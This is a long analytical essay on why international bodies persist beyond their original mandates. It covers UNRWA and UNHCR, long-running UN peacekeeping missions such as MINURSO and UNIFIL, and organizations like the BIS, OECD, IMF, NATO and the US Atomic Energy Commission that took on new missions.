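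Resettlement is the harder question. JCFA points out that UNHCR resettled 2.2 million refugees between 2003 and 2024, or about 100,000 a year. At that rate, resettling all 5.9 million people registered with UNRWA would take almost 60 years, even if they received every place. The United Nations also tried resettlement in the 1950s and created a fund for it, but the refugees and host governments resisted. Critics can answer that the refugees were able to refuse because the agency kept feeding them. That may be partly true, but ending the food aid would have forced hungry people to choose between starvation and a claim the Assembly had endorsed.

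UNRWA's defenders disagree about its future. When UN reviewers suggested gradually moving its services to host governments while the agency kept the refugees' records and spoke for their rights, the Palestinian organization BADIL condemned the options as steps towards dismantling UNRWA. Separating the services from the refugees' political claim might make it easier to close the schools in stages, which some refugees fear.

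### What a comparison of the two agencies can settle

| | UNRWA | UNHCR |
|---|---|---|
| First limit | Works money to June 1951 | Three years from January 1951 |
| Present limit | 30 June 2029 | None since 2003 |
| People served | Refugees from one conflict | Refugees from most of the world |
| Main work | Schools, clinics and relief | Legal protection, aid, return and resettlement |
| Condition for ending | A settlement others must reach | An end to the world's refugee problem |

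The UN General Assembly created UNRWA and UNHCR within about a year of each other, with short mandates and little guaranteed money, and both still operate. So the peculiarities of the Palestinian conflict cannot fully explain why relief agencies outlast their original mandates. UNHCR's record is also fairly good evidence of continuing need. If it had closed on schedule at the end of 1953, governments would have had to build a replacement three years later to help Hungarian refugees.

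UNHCR can finish helping one group of refugees and move on to another. When the war in Algeria ended in 1962, most of the Algerian refugees went home, and the office turned to other people. UNRWA cannot move to a crisis outside its own region, so the settlement that would complete its work would also end the agency. This makes UNRWA's persistence look worse than UNHCR's, although UNHCR has found it easier to become permanent.

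Comparing UNRWA with UNHCR cannot show whether UNRWA has prolonged the conflict. Nobody can observe how Palestinians would have fared under UNHCR since 1950, and the closest comparable cases suggest different answers. The Sahrawis in Algeria have had UNHCR's help for about half a century without a solution, which suggests that a territorial dispute can keep people in camps whichever agency serves them. After 2003, however, UNHCR helped more than a thousand Palestinians who had fled Iraq, which is outside UNRWA's area, resettle in countries that agreed to take them. Those groups were small, and neither case is strong evidence about millions of people whose neighbours refuse to absorb them.

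A peace settlement would be a better test. If it gave the refugees a recognized choice of where to live and the agency still kept its schools, staff and rolls years later, critics would have a strong case that the agency had become entrenched.

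## UN peacekeeping and observer missions in unresolved conflicts

Like UNRWA's work, the UN's oldest military missions can end only after others reach a peace settlement. At the start of 2026 the UN was still running six missions created between 1948 and 1991 for conflicts that were still unresolved. Two have no end date, so the Security Council must decide to close them. The other four needed a new vote every six or twelve months. The mission in Western Sahara lapsed on 31 October 2026 because the Council could not agree on a text, and UNIFIL, the force in Lebanon, is due to stop operating on 31 December.

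### Missions with and without a renewal date

The UN Truce Supervision Organization (UNTSO) is the oldest of the six. In May 1948, during the war over Israel's founding, the Security Council called for a truce and asked the UN's mediator to supervise it with the help of military observers, unarmed officers on loan from member states. In 1949, Israel signed armistices with Egypt, Lebanon, Jordan and Syria. The Council then asked the Secretary-General to keep as many observers as the armistices required but set no date for them to leave, and about 150 remain.

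Observers reached Kashmir in January 1949 to monitor the ceasefire between India and Pakistan. They became the UN Military Observer Group in India and Pakistan (UNMOGIP), and in 1951 the Security Council told them to continue, again without an end date. After the 1971 war the two countries agreed on a new line between their armies, and India has argued ever since that the group's mandate lapsed with the old ceasefire line. Pakistan disagrees, and successive secretaries-general have held that only the Council can end the mission. India stopped reporting ceasefire violations to the group, and in 2014 asked it to leave a government building in New Delhi. About 40 observers remain. To close the group, India would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, but China, Pakistan's ally, could veto the decision.

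A host country can sometimes end a mission without the Security Council. After the Suez crisis of 1956, Egypt accepted a UN force on its border with Israel with no end date. In May 1967 President Gamal Abdel Nasser told the force to leave, the Secretary-General complied, and Egypt and Israel were at war within three weeks.

The Security Council gave its later missions short terms. In 1964, after fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, it sent a force to Cyprus for three months. In 1974 it sent a force to the Golan Heights for six months to separate the Israeli and Syrian armies, and it has renewed that force's mandate about a hundred times.

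| Mission | Created | First term | If the Council does nothing | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNTSO, Middle East | 1948 | None | Continues | Operating |
| UNMOGIP, Kashmir | 1949 | None | Continues | Operating, though India disputes its mandate |
| UNFICYP, Cyprus | 1964 | Three months | Lapses | Operating on one-year terms |
| UNDOF, Golan | 1974 | Six months | Lapses | Operating on six-month terms |
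| UNIFIL, Lebanon | 1978 | Six months | Lapses | Stops operating on 31 December |
| MINURSO, Western Sahara | 1991 | Until a referendum planned for January 1992 | Lapses | Lapsed on 31 October |

Until 2026 no permanent member had vetoed a renewal of any of the last four missions, but vetoes had blocked renewals elsewhere. In 1999 China vetoed the renewal of a UN force in Macedonia, which had just recognized Taiwan. In 2009 Russia vetoed an extension of the 16-year-old observer mission in Georgia. Russia had recognized the breakaway region of Abkhazia as independent the year before and would not accept a text that implied otherwise.

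### Western Sahara: a referendum that never took place

Spain gave up its colony of Western Sahara in 1976, and Morocco and the Polisario Front, which wants independence, fought over it until a UN-brokered ceasefire in 1991. The UN Mission for the Referendum in Western Sahara (MINURSO) was to monitor the truce and organize a vote between independence and union with Morocco, but the two sides could not agree on who was entitled to vote. By early 2000 UN officials had examined nearly 200,000 applicants and accepted about 86,000. Rejected applicants had filed so many appeals that the UN gave up on the timetable for the vote.

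The mission stayed on to watch the ceasefire and clear mines, but the ceasefire collapsed in 2020. Morocco meanwhile strengthened its hold. Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) puts Morocco's share of the territory at over three-quarters and estimates that settlers of Moroccan origin make up nearly two-thirds of the half-million residents. Any vote that excluded the settlers would now leave out most residents.

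Agreement on the Council weakened too. Russia began abstaining on the yearly renewals in 2018. In October 2025 the Council renewed the mission by 11 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to the United Nations' *With 11 Members Voting in Favour, 3 Abstaining, Security Council Adopts Resolution* (2025). That resolution made Morocco's 2007 proposal for self-government under Moroccan sovereignty the basis for talks.

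A year later the United States, which recognizes Moroccan sovereignty and drafts the Council's texts on the territory, wanted to go further. Its first draft would have ended peacekeeping on 30 April 2027 and halved the staff, according to The Rio Times' *Sahara Draft Text Ends UN Force on 30 April* (2026). Other members objected. A UN source told El Masaiti (2026), in *US revises Sahara resolution draft, retains Moroccan autonomy plan as sole basis*, that the United States had then dropped the fixed timetable and left the mission's future size to later recommendations by the Secretary-General.

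Reports differ on what the Council voted on. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, writes that the text would have closed the peacekeeping mission on 30 April 2027 and replaced it with a political one. Western Sahara Resource Watch's *US and Russia veto competing Western Sahara resolutions, leaving MINURSO’s future uncertain* links to the draft and describes an extension of the mission to 31 October 2027 under a new name without the word "Referendum". The second account fits the late revision better. Under either version, Morocco's plan would have become the only basis for negotiation.

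On 30 October 2026 eleven members voted for the American draft, three abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed extending the mission for a year with no changes. Three members voted for that draft, the United States voted against it, and eleven abstained. The Russian draft was six votes short of the nine it needed, so the American vote against it made no legal difference, although some accounts call this a double veto.

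*Lo que revelaron las intervenciones en el Consejo de Seguridad* (2026), published by the pro-Sahrawi site No te olvides del Sahara Occidental, summarizes the explanations several members gave after the vote. Russia argued that the Council has no power to decide who is sovereign over Western Sahara. China, which abstained on the American draft, complained that the text pushed one side towards a predetermined result and that members had too little time to consult. Denmark voted for the draft but said its vote did not recognize Moroccan sovereignty.

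The mandate of the UN mission in Western Sahara ran out at midnight the next day. The mission had an authorized strength of 534 and a yearly budget of more than $62 million, and the UN is now sending home about 160 military observers, releasing 180 civilian and affiliated staff and closing about 13 sites, according to the Associated Press' *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires* (2026). A smaller team reporting to the UN's Department of Operational Support is overseeing the return of other countries' equipment and the disposal of the UN's own.

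The UN's negotiator, Staffan de Mistura, kept his post because he works for the Secretary-General, not the mission. allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026) reports that he will keep seeking a settlement. Morocco wants his efforts to stop as well. Its royal office called the UN's political process "suspended" and wants the Council to take the dispute off its agenda, according to Al Mouahidi's *Royal Office* (2026).

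### Why the default mattered

At least 12 of the Council's 15 members voted on 30 October for a text that would have kept the mission going for a time, eleven for the American draft and Russia for its own. The mission ended because no single text had enough support. Under UNTSO's legal design, the same votes would have let the mission continue unchanged, which is what the Russian draft proposed and only three members voted for.

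The expiry date also gave an advantage to whoever minded a lapse least. Morocco preferred no mission to the old one, and the United States called the status quo unacceptable. Washington could therefore make the other members choose between its text and letting the mission lapse, and Russia vetoed the text. Polisario's representative thanked Russia for the veto, although the movement regretted the resulting closure. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, blamed the members who had not backed his draft.

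A short extension might have saved the mission. In the early 2000s the Council several times renewed it for only two or three months to allow more talks, but on 30 October it did not vote on such an extension.

India has wanted the UN observers out of Kashmir for over fifty years, and Morocco had come to want the same in Western Sahara. Morocco, the weaker country, got its way because deadlock in the Security Council closed the mission in Western Sahara, whereas deadlock keeps the one in Kashmir open. The comparison is imperfect because the Kashmir group is tiny and cheap and India can ignore it, so India has less reason to press the matter.

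Expiry by default cannot be the whole explanation, because MINURSO was renewed in earlier years under the same rule. A renewal date gave opponents a way to close the mission, but they also needed a permanent member willing to let it end.

### Lebanon: a last extension

The Security Council agreed to end UNIFIL, with long notice. In June 2025 Lebanon asked for the usual one-year renewal, and the Secretary-General recommended it, but the United States refused to continue as before. Its delegate noted that the first "I" in UNIFIL stands for "interim" and said her country would support no further extension, according to the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2790 (2025), Security Council Extends Mandate* (2025). France, which drafted the text, obtained 16 more months in return for accepting a final date.

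All 15 members voted for resolution 2790 in August 2025, but several were openly unhappy with it. China regretted "the stubborn insistence of a permanent member". Britain was disappointed that the Council had decided without first assessing the effects of withdrawal, and Greece would have preferred to tie the end to conditions instead of a date. The old mandate was about to expire, so these members were choosing between a 16-month extension and possibly no mandate at all. Their votes are therefore poor evidence that they wanted the force to close.

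The UN Security Council's resolution gives UNIFIL a year from 31 December 2026 to withdraw. During that year its troops may guard UN bases and convoys, rescue UN staff and aid workers in danger, evacuate casualties and, as far as they are able, help to protect civilians. Liquidation begins only after that, and a small guard may stay until it is finished, so some peacekeepers will probably be in Lebanon into 2028.

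The plan assumed that the Lebanese army would take over the south. In March 2026 Israel and Hezbollah went to war again, and Israeli troops now occupy much of the area. The 7,500 peacekeepers will nonetheless start to leave on 1 January, according to ABC News' *UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026). About 11,000 people still live in a few villages inside the occupied zone and depend on UNIFIL to escort the convoys that connect them with the rest of the country. *As UNIFIL winds down, Israeli presence in Lebanon complicates handover process* (Stracquadanio, 2026) cites sources who said the handover of some UN positions may be only a formality, because the Lebanese army may be unable to reach them. Finke's criticism that fixed dates can arrive when the danger is at its worst fits this case well.

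Governments have not agreed on a replacement for UNIFIL. The resolution asked the Secretary-General for options by 1 June 2026, but France, the United States, Lebanon and Israel still had competing proposals at the end of November, according to Ya Libnan's *UN peacekeepers to exit Lebanon after nearly 50 years, watch* (2026). Lebanon wants a successor with a UN mandate, but Israel National News' *UNIFIL warns of fragile security situation ahead of January 2027 withdrawal* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States oppose any replacement force. On about 20 November, all 15 Security Council members issued a statement supporting UNIFIL. The Council's president declined to comment on whether that meant support beyond 31 December, according to Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026).

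The Council could extend UNIFIL again even after a resolution calls an extension "final". That would take nine votes and no American veto, like any other renewal. If there were a veto, states could set up a force outside the UN. Egypt, Israel and the United States did this in the Sinai after the Soviet Union opposed the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel and the Council let the UN force there lapse. Their force is still there. UNTSO could also keep observing the 1949 armistice between Israel and Lebanon, because its mandate does not expire with UNIFIL's.

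### The four that remain

The Golan force comes up for renewal every June and December, so its next vote should fall due on the day UNIFIL stops operating. In December 2024, when the Syrian government fell, Israeli troops moved into the buffer zone that the force patrols, and they have stayed. The Cyprus force has come up for renewal each January in recent years. Unlike the others, it is partly funded by some of those who want it most. The government of Cyprus pays about a third of its cost, and Greece makes a fixed yearly contribution.

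The UN's regular budget, which the General Assembly approves, funds UNTSO and the Kashmir group, so the Assembly can shrink them even though only the Security Council can close them. Funding shortfalls are a growing threat to missions of both designs. In October 2025 UN officials announced that they would send home about a quarter of all peacekeeping troops and police because contributions, above all from the United States, had fallen short. A mission can keep its mandate and lose most of its personnel, as UNRWA has kept its mandate while cutting its services.

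### Whether peacekeepers prolong conflicts

The United States argued for ending both missions partly on the grounds that they preserved a stalemate. Scholars have made the same argument about peacekeeping in general. When neither army can win, both keep losing soldiers and money, and at some point compromise becomes better than fighting on. Peacekeepers reduce those losses, so leaders can put off a compromise that would require them to give up territory or explain a concession to voters. Fighting also shows each side how strong the other is, and when it stops, both can go on believing that they would win if it resumed.

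The opposing argument is that leaders compromise more easily when nobody is shooting. A government that signs a concession the day after an attack looks weak, and neither side will disarm unless someone reliable is monitoring the other.

In *The Peacekeeping–Peacemaking Dilemma* (2005), the political scientists Michael Greig and Paul Diehl tested the two views using data on long-running rivalries between states and on civil wars since 1945. They compared how often the parties negotiated or accepted mediation, and how often the talks succeeded, with and without peacekeepers. The results broadly favoured the pessimists, as diplomacy was generally rarer and less successful where peacekeepers were present. The pattern was clearer between states than in civil wars.

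One objection is that the UN sends peacekeepers to the conflicts that are hardest to settle. Greig and Diehl controlled for the severity of each conflict, but they could not control for factors that no dataset records, such as whether a government privately intends never to hold a referendum.

Virginia Page Fortna, also a political scientist, studied a different outcome, whether war resumes after a ceasefire. In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), she followed ceasefires in civil wars since the Second World War and estimated the risk of renewed fighting at each point, given that peace had lasted until then. Peace lasted substantially longer with peacekeepers, especially after the Cold War, once she accounted for how difficult each case was, including whether one side had won outright and how deadly the war had been. Without those adjustments, peacekeepers appeared to make little difference.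 In a 2008 book, she estimated that peacekeepers reduced the risk of renewed war by more than half. Her study of wars between states, which are closer to the cases of Kashmir and the Golan, also found that ceasefires held longer with peacekeepers.

In the same year as her book, Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti tried to address the selection problem by matching each conflict that received a UN mission with a similar one that did not. They found that missions made peace last longer after a war had stopped, but they found no evidence that missions sent into a continuing war shortened it.

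Both findings can be true at once, because peacekeepers may slow down war and settlement together. Suppose that a truce without peacekeepers has a 10 per cent chance each year of breaking down into war and a 5 per cent chance of ending in a settlement. With peacekeepers, suppose the chances fall to 4 and 3 per cent. (The figures are invented, though the fall in the risk of war is in line with Fortna's estimate.)

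| | Without peacekeepers | With peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Truce ends in settlement, not war | 33% | 43% |
| Average length of the truce | 6.7 years | 14.3 years |
| Still unresolved after 20 years | 4% | 23% |

In this example, peacekeepers delay a settlement but make one more likely in the end. They make it more likely only if they reduce the chance of a settlement by a smaller proportion than they reduce the risk of war. If the yearly chance of a settlement fell to 1 per cent instead of 3, only a fifth of truces would end in a settlement, and the critics would be right. No study seems to have estimated both effects on the same conflicts in a way that shows whether this is so. The last row may also explain why old missions look like failures. A mission reaches its twentieth year only if there has been no settlement, and one that prevents war is more likely to last that long.

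Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether peacekeeping removes the pressure to settle. Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979 while a UN force stood between them in the Sinai. Cyprus has been mostly calm since 1974, but in 2004 referendums on a UN plan to reunite the island, 65 per cent of Turkish Cypriots voted in favour and 76 per cent of Greek Cypriots voted against. The Greek Cypriots seem to have felt no pressure to settle, though they had another reason to feel safe, since their republic was to join the European Union a week later whatever the result.

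Western Sahara had 29 years of ceasefire without a settlement, and the six years of low-level fighting that followed have not produced one. The end of the mission might lead to one, but its effect will be hard to judge because American pressure in favour of Morocco's plan has grown over the same period and might contribute more to any deal. In Lebanon, the war and the occupation came before UNIFIL's withdrawal, so further fighting there in 2027 would not by itself show that the force had been preventing it.

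## Organizations that found a new mission after the first one ended

Some organizations have completed or lost their first task and taken up another. The sociologist David Sills called this the "succession of goals" in *The Volunteers* (1957), the classic study of the subject. He studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American polio charity that President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938. It later took the name of its fund-raising appeal, the March of Dimes.

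In April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, after a trial that the March of Dimes had paid for. In a 1957 book, Sills asked what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done their job (*Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, e-Volunteerism). The charity turned to birth defects in 1958 (Vigue (2022), in *March of Dimes begins*). It kept up its polio work too, because many people had not had all their polio injections and earlier patients still needed care.

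Most of the charity's assets could be used against diseases other than polio. In January 1954 it had volunteers in 3,100 counties and was trying to raise $75 million, according to the newspaper report *Leads Dimes Drive*. It also had experience of paying for medical research, and millions of people were used to giving it small sums.

The charity's leaders chose the new mission without needing outside approval. Donors could have stopped giving, so each January's appeal gave them some say in whether the charity continued. But their gifts were a poor measure of need. According to PBS, the charity received nearly half of all donations to health charities by 1954, although polio was a smaller threat than heart disease, cancer or tuberculosis.

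### The bank for German reparations

Governments created the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel in 1930 to collect and distribute Germany's reparations for the First World War. They suspended the payments in July 1931 and cancelled them a year later.

Central bankers already had another use for the BIS. In 1925 Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England, suggested a private club for central bankers. Bernholz (2009), in *Are international organizations like the Bank for International Settlements unable to die?*, argues that they used the reparations plan to get one. The plan gave the bank the general purpose of helping money move between countries. It also let the bank earn its own income and let its directors, who included the main central bank governors, change most of its statutes. The BIS cut its staff from 115 to 78 between 1931 and 1934, and built up a business holding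 and exchanging gold for central banks.

During the Second World War, Germany continued to pay interest on investments that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) had made there in 1930–31. Towards the end of the war, this interest supplied 82 per cent of the bank's revenue. Germany paid much of it in gold, some of it looted from occupied countries. The general manager, Roger Auboin, later said the bank had no legal right to refuse the payments. Bernholz thinks the BIS could not have survived the war financially without them, and that its managers took the serious risk of accepting them for that reason. The BIS returned 3.7 tonnes of looted gold in 1948, according to its own history.

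By then it had also survived an attempt to abolish it. At the Bretton Woods conference of July 1944, where the Allies planned the postwar monetary system, Norway proposed liquidating the bank. The US Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, wanted this done at once. Dean Acheson of the State Department and the British delegation under John Maynard Keynes preferred to let it operate until the war ended (*U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*). The delegates recommended liquidation "at the earliest possible moment". They voted down an American proposal to bar any country that dealt with the BIS from the new International Monetary Fund (IMF).

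The resolution was only a recommendation. Dissolving the BIS required a three-quarters majority at its general meeting, and the United States was not a member. American officials wrote to every government that had backed the resolution, but the results were "practically nil", according to the National Advisory Council's *Bank for International Settlements*, a secret US staff paper from about 1948. By then, the IMF and the World Bank had stopped regarding the BIS as a competitor. The paper advised Washington to drop the matter and said there was no need to revoke the resolution formally.

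The delay that European central banks had lobbied for gave the BIS time to become useful. In November 1947, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg chose it to work out what they owed each other. In 1950, 18 countries gave it the same job in the European Payments Union, despite initial opposition from the IMF and the United States. Each month the BIS set a country's deficits with some members against its surpluses with others, so that the country had to settle only the difference. Swiss records show that the planners wanted to avoid creating another bank, as Keohane's theory would predict.

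Bernholz lists eleven reasons why international organizations survive, including treaties that are hard to undo, tax-free salaries, broad founding tasks and independent income. He finds all of them at the BIS, so its history cannot show which ones mattered. Many organizations that did not survive also had treaties and privileged staff. The BIS was more unusual in funding itself and in having a board made up of its main customers.

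### From Marshall aid to the OECD

Sixteen European countries set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) in April 1948 to share out Marshall aid, American money for postwar recovery. They first described it as temporary, meant to last the four years of the aid. By March 1952 the work of sharing out aid was nearly over, but they kept the OEEC to reduce barriers to trade and payments among themselves. It had also come close to merging with NATO, the Western military alliance, over rearmament, according to Pierre's *The OEEC and NATO Secretariats in the Early 1950s* (2026).

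In December 1958 a quarrel over trade between the six members of the new European Economic Community and the other countries threatened to break up the OEEC. Patel, in *The Legacy of Discontinued International Organizations*, quotes the German diplomat Karl Werkmeister, who wrote a year later that if the OEEC closed, governments would immediately have to found new bodies to do its work.

The United States proposed the next mission. Its March 1960 memorandum, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Mission at the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, called the OEEC an outstanding success whose main objectives members had "largely realized". It recommended a reconstituted body, with the United States and Canada as full members, that would consult on economic growth and encourage aid to poorer countries. The United States did not want the new organization to support trade discrimination,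 and asked for a review of the OEEC's trade code to see which parts were worth keeping.

*Der Stand der wirtschaftlichen Integration Europas im Herbst 1960* (1960), an article in a German trade-union journal, reported that some Europeans feared the new organization would lose the powers that had made the OEEC successful. The United States also refused to bind itself to coordinate its economic policy with the others, and the negotiators settled on weaker wording. Twenty governments signed the convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in December 1960, and the OECD replaced the OEEC the following September. The two are legally the same organization, because the convention carried over the OEEC's legal personality.

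### The IMF after fixed exchange rates

The Bretton Woods conference gave the IMF the job of overseeing a system of fixed exchange rates and lending to governments that ran short of foreign currency. President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in August 1971, and by March 1973 the main currencies were floating.

Member governments settled the Fund's new legal role. France wanted to go back to fixed rates, and the United States wanted countries to be free to float. They reached a compromise in November 1975. Under an amendment that took effect in 1978, each member could choose its own exchange-rate arrangement and the Fund would monitor members' policies.

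The Fund's management had more influence over its lending. In early 1974 the managing director, Johannes Witteveen, proposed borrowing money to lend to countries hit by the rise in oil prices, although the US Treasury was reluctant. Lending to countries in difficulty was part of the Fund's original job, so this mostly expanded an existing task.

Bernholz shows that IMF lending grew with the oil shock, the Mexican debt crisis of 1982, the fall of the Soviet Union and the Asian crisis of 1997, and usually shrank afterwards. In 2008 the Fund was cutting about 380 posts because it had few borrowers and little income, when the banking crisis revived demand for its loans. The cuts suggest that its staff could not create work for themselves. Critics, however, argued that the prospect of a rescue encouraged reckless lending. In 2000 most members of a commission appointed by the US Congress and led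 by the economist Allan Meltzer recommended restricting the Fund to short-term loans, but the US Treasury defended its existing role.

### NATO without the Soviet Union

Twelve countries founded NATO in 1949 to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. In 1990, as the Cold War ended, NATO's leaders declared that the Soviet Union and its allies were no longer adversaries, and the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991. Many scholars expected NATO to break up too, since alliances usually do after victory. The National Interest's *Is There Life After Victory?* points out that the Soviet-American partnership of the Second World War lasted only a few months after the fighting ended.

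Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, explains NATO's survival by the kind of assets it had built up. An asset is specific if it suits one purpose, place or partner, and general if it is useful for many. A naval base in the western Pacific is useful against a new danger only if that danger arises nearby, but an aircraft carrier can sail elsewhere. Institutions also have assets, including their rules, staff and routines. Wallander sorts NATO's into three groups:

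- Assets specific to the Soviet threat, such as the nuclear strategy and the troops massed in West Germany.
- Assets specific to mistrust among members, such as multinational command, which made it hard for West Germany to act alone.
- General assets, such as the permanent council, the military headquarters, and common standards for equipment and communications.

If Wallander is right, NATO should have shed the assets meant to counter a Soviet attack and put the others to new uses. It did cut its forces against the Soviet threat heavily. The United States reduced its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and the alliance withdrew 80 per cent of its shorter-range nuclear weapons. In 1995 it used its existing headquarters to run a peace force in Bosnia, and gave each country's troops their own sector, as it had in West Germany. It also opened its exercises to former enemies, and had to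 share standards it had kept secret for forty years because, one official told Wallander, the fuel nozzles would not have fitted otherwise.

The change was slower than this suggests. Officials told Wallander that until about 1993 NATO persisted through inertia, American leadership and a widespread feeling that it must not disappear. When war broke out in Yugoslavia, many officers and officials resisted any task other than defending members' territory. Her theory therefore explains how NATO adapted better than it explains why NATO lasted long enough to do so. Her main sources were fifteen American officials who had worked on the changes and had some reason to credit the institution they had helped to preserve. Her classification of some assets as general may also rely on hindsight, since it is easy to call an asset general after someone has found a second use for it.

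Williams (2018), a former NATO official, calls the Cold War alliance a "single purpose, single use organization" in *Crisis Management versus Collective Defense*. His reserve unit travelled from London to the same place in West Germany every year to practise reporting on the same Soviet army. He and Wallander disagree partly about labels, because Wallander also classes such forces and plans as specific to the Soviet threat. But Williams thinks the Balkan wars saved the military headquarters from redundancy. If so, NATO also needed luck, because assets that can serve many purposes are of little use until a suitable problem arises.

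NATO's staff wanted it to continue. Williams was one of the speechwriters for three secretaries-general who repeatedly argued for its existence. McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, accepts that organizations have strong "survival instincts" but argues that these alone could not sustain NATO, which lasts only as long as its members want it. He thinks they wanted it because it was part of a much wider set of relationships among them.

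### The Warsaw Pact as a test

The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance in eastern Europe, also lost its original purpose when the Cold War ended, and it dissolved in July 1991. Like NATO, it had a joint command and regular exercises, and its armies' equipment was more standardized than NATO's because most of it was of Soviet design. Its dissolution suggests that general military assets are not enough to save an alliance.

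The Warsaw Pact lacked the means to settle mistrust among its members. In 1968 Soviet-led Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, a fellow member. After 1989 the new governments in Budapest, Prague and Warsaw wanted Soviet soldiers to leave, and saw Moscow as a more likely threat than the West. Wallander's theory is consistent with this, since she expects an alliance to last only if its assets fit the problems its members face. But probably no design would have kept those governments in an alliance with the country they feared. NATO and the Pact differed in both their assets and their members' wishes, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains why only NATO survived.

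The Pact's end supports McCalla more directly. In June 1990 its leaders, at Mikhail Gorbachev's urging, agreed to consider turning it into a political alliance of equal states. It had a proposed new mission and a powerful sponsor, but most members did not want it. The Pact provides less evidence about the role of staff, because Soviet officers ran its command and it had nothing like NATO's international civil service.

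### Who chose the new mission

| Organization | Task lost | Who proposed the next one | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Reparations, 1931–32 | Central bankers | US Treasury |
| OEEC | Marshall aid, about 1952 | Members; the United States in 1960 | Europeans who feared a weaker body |
| IMF | Fixed exchange rates, 1971–73 | Members; its managing director on oil loans | France on floating rates; US Treasury on oil loans |
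| NATO | Soviet threat, 1991 | Members, with help from staff | Officers and officials attached to territorial defence |

Staff alone did not redefine any of the four international bodies. The BIS comes closest, but its rescuers were mainly the central bank governors who owned and used it, and they were at odds with some of their own governments. The March of Dimes is a clearer case of leaders choosing a new mission themselves. Senior officials can also be both staff and representatives of a member state. John Shalikashvili, who in 1993 proposed Partnership for Peace, the programme that brought former enemies into NATO's exercises, was then both NATO's supreme commander in Europe and a general of its most powerful member, the United States.

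An organization can take on a useful new task without becoming entrenched. UNHCR's wider work with refugees outside Europe was useful, and the General Assembly could still have let the agency lapse. Williams warned in 2018 that two decades of interventions abroad had weakened NATO's ability to defend its own territory, and four years later Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made territorial defense its main task again. If members had dissolved NATO in 1991, they would probably have had to rebuild it.

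But a useful organization is also harder to close. Closing the BIS in 1945 would mostly have inconvenienced central bankers, but by 1950 it would have disrupted payments among 18 countries, and the governments that had voted to liquidate it could no longer easily do so. The OEEC's members avoided this problem by writing a new treaty, which each government had to ratify and any could have declined to join. The other three bodies never had to win their members' consent again in this way, although the IMF's members did vote on its amended rules.

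## Two state-backed technology monopolies: atomic energy and satellites

During the Cold War the United States helped create two bodies that, unlike the March of Dimes, NATO and the other organizations that found a second mission, had a legal monopoly on their work or nearly had one. From 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission owned all the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Intelsat, an intergovernmental organization founded in 1964, ran the only global system of communications satellites. Neither monopoly had an end date, but both opened to competitors within about twenty years.

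### The Manhattan Project's successor

The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 to build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1945 it had done so, and had also built uranium and plutonium factories, a weapons laboratory and a workforce of tens of thousands. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and on 1 January 1947 a commission of five civilians took over the factories and laboratories. The Army formally abolished the project in August 1947, about two years after the war ended, but the commission that replaced it had much greater legal powers.

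The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissile material in the country and of nearly every plant that could produce it. Companies could run the plants under contract, but they could not own them or patent ways of making the material. The Act also created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which covered information about making nuclear weapons or fissile material from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone who had never worked for the government.

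The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) set no end date for the monopoly, but it did set a condition for relaxing part of the secrecy. The United States would share information on industrial uses with other countries once there were "effective and enforceable safeguards" against military use. Unusually, the Act also specified that Congress would decide when this condition was met. The safeguards were supposed to come from an international authority that the United States had proposed to the UN in June 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Congress never declared that the condition had been met, and instead rewrote the law.

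### How the atomic monopoly opened

The American monopoly did not stop other governments from developing atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. In 1953 Britain began building Calder Hall, a plant that would make both plutonium and electricity, and in June 1954 a small Soviet reactor at Obninsk began to supply a power grid. American law still barred companies from owning reactors and kept diplomats from offering much help to allies who wanted them. President Eisenhower had proposed to the UN in December 1953 that the nuclear powers share material for peaceful uses, but Congress had to change the law before the United States could do so.

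U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) let companies own and run reactors under a licence from the Commission, and let the government make agreements with other countries on civilian nuclear power. The government kept ownership of the fissile material, so companies had to lease their fuel. Some senators held the bill up for days because they feared that private utilities would profit from taxpayer-funded research.

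American companies had asked for the 1954 law, but they were slow to use it because coal was cheap and nobody could say what a reactor accident would cost. From 1955 the Commission offered research money and free use of fuel to utilities that would build reactors. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million and promised to pay up to $500 million of that. Companies would probably have needed less persuading if industry demand had been the main reason for the law. Foreign competition and Eisenhower's diplomacy better explain its timing.

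Industry mattered more in the next step, when Congress let companies own fissile material in August 1964. The previous December, a New Jersey utility had ordered a reactor that it expected to compete with coal. The government also needed less fissile material than before, and in January President Johnson announced that the government would cut production of enriched uranium by a quarter. According to a legal note reproduced by CustomsMobile, the new law repealed the section on government ownership but kept the Commission's power to regulate materials, plants and exports. The government also remained the country's only enricher of uranium until it sold that business in 1998.

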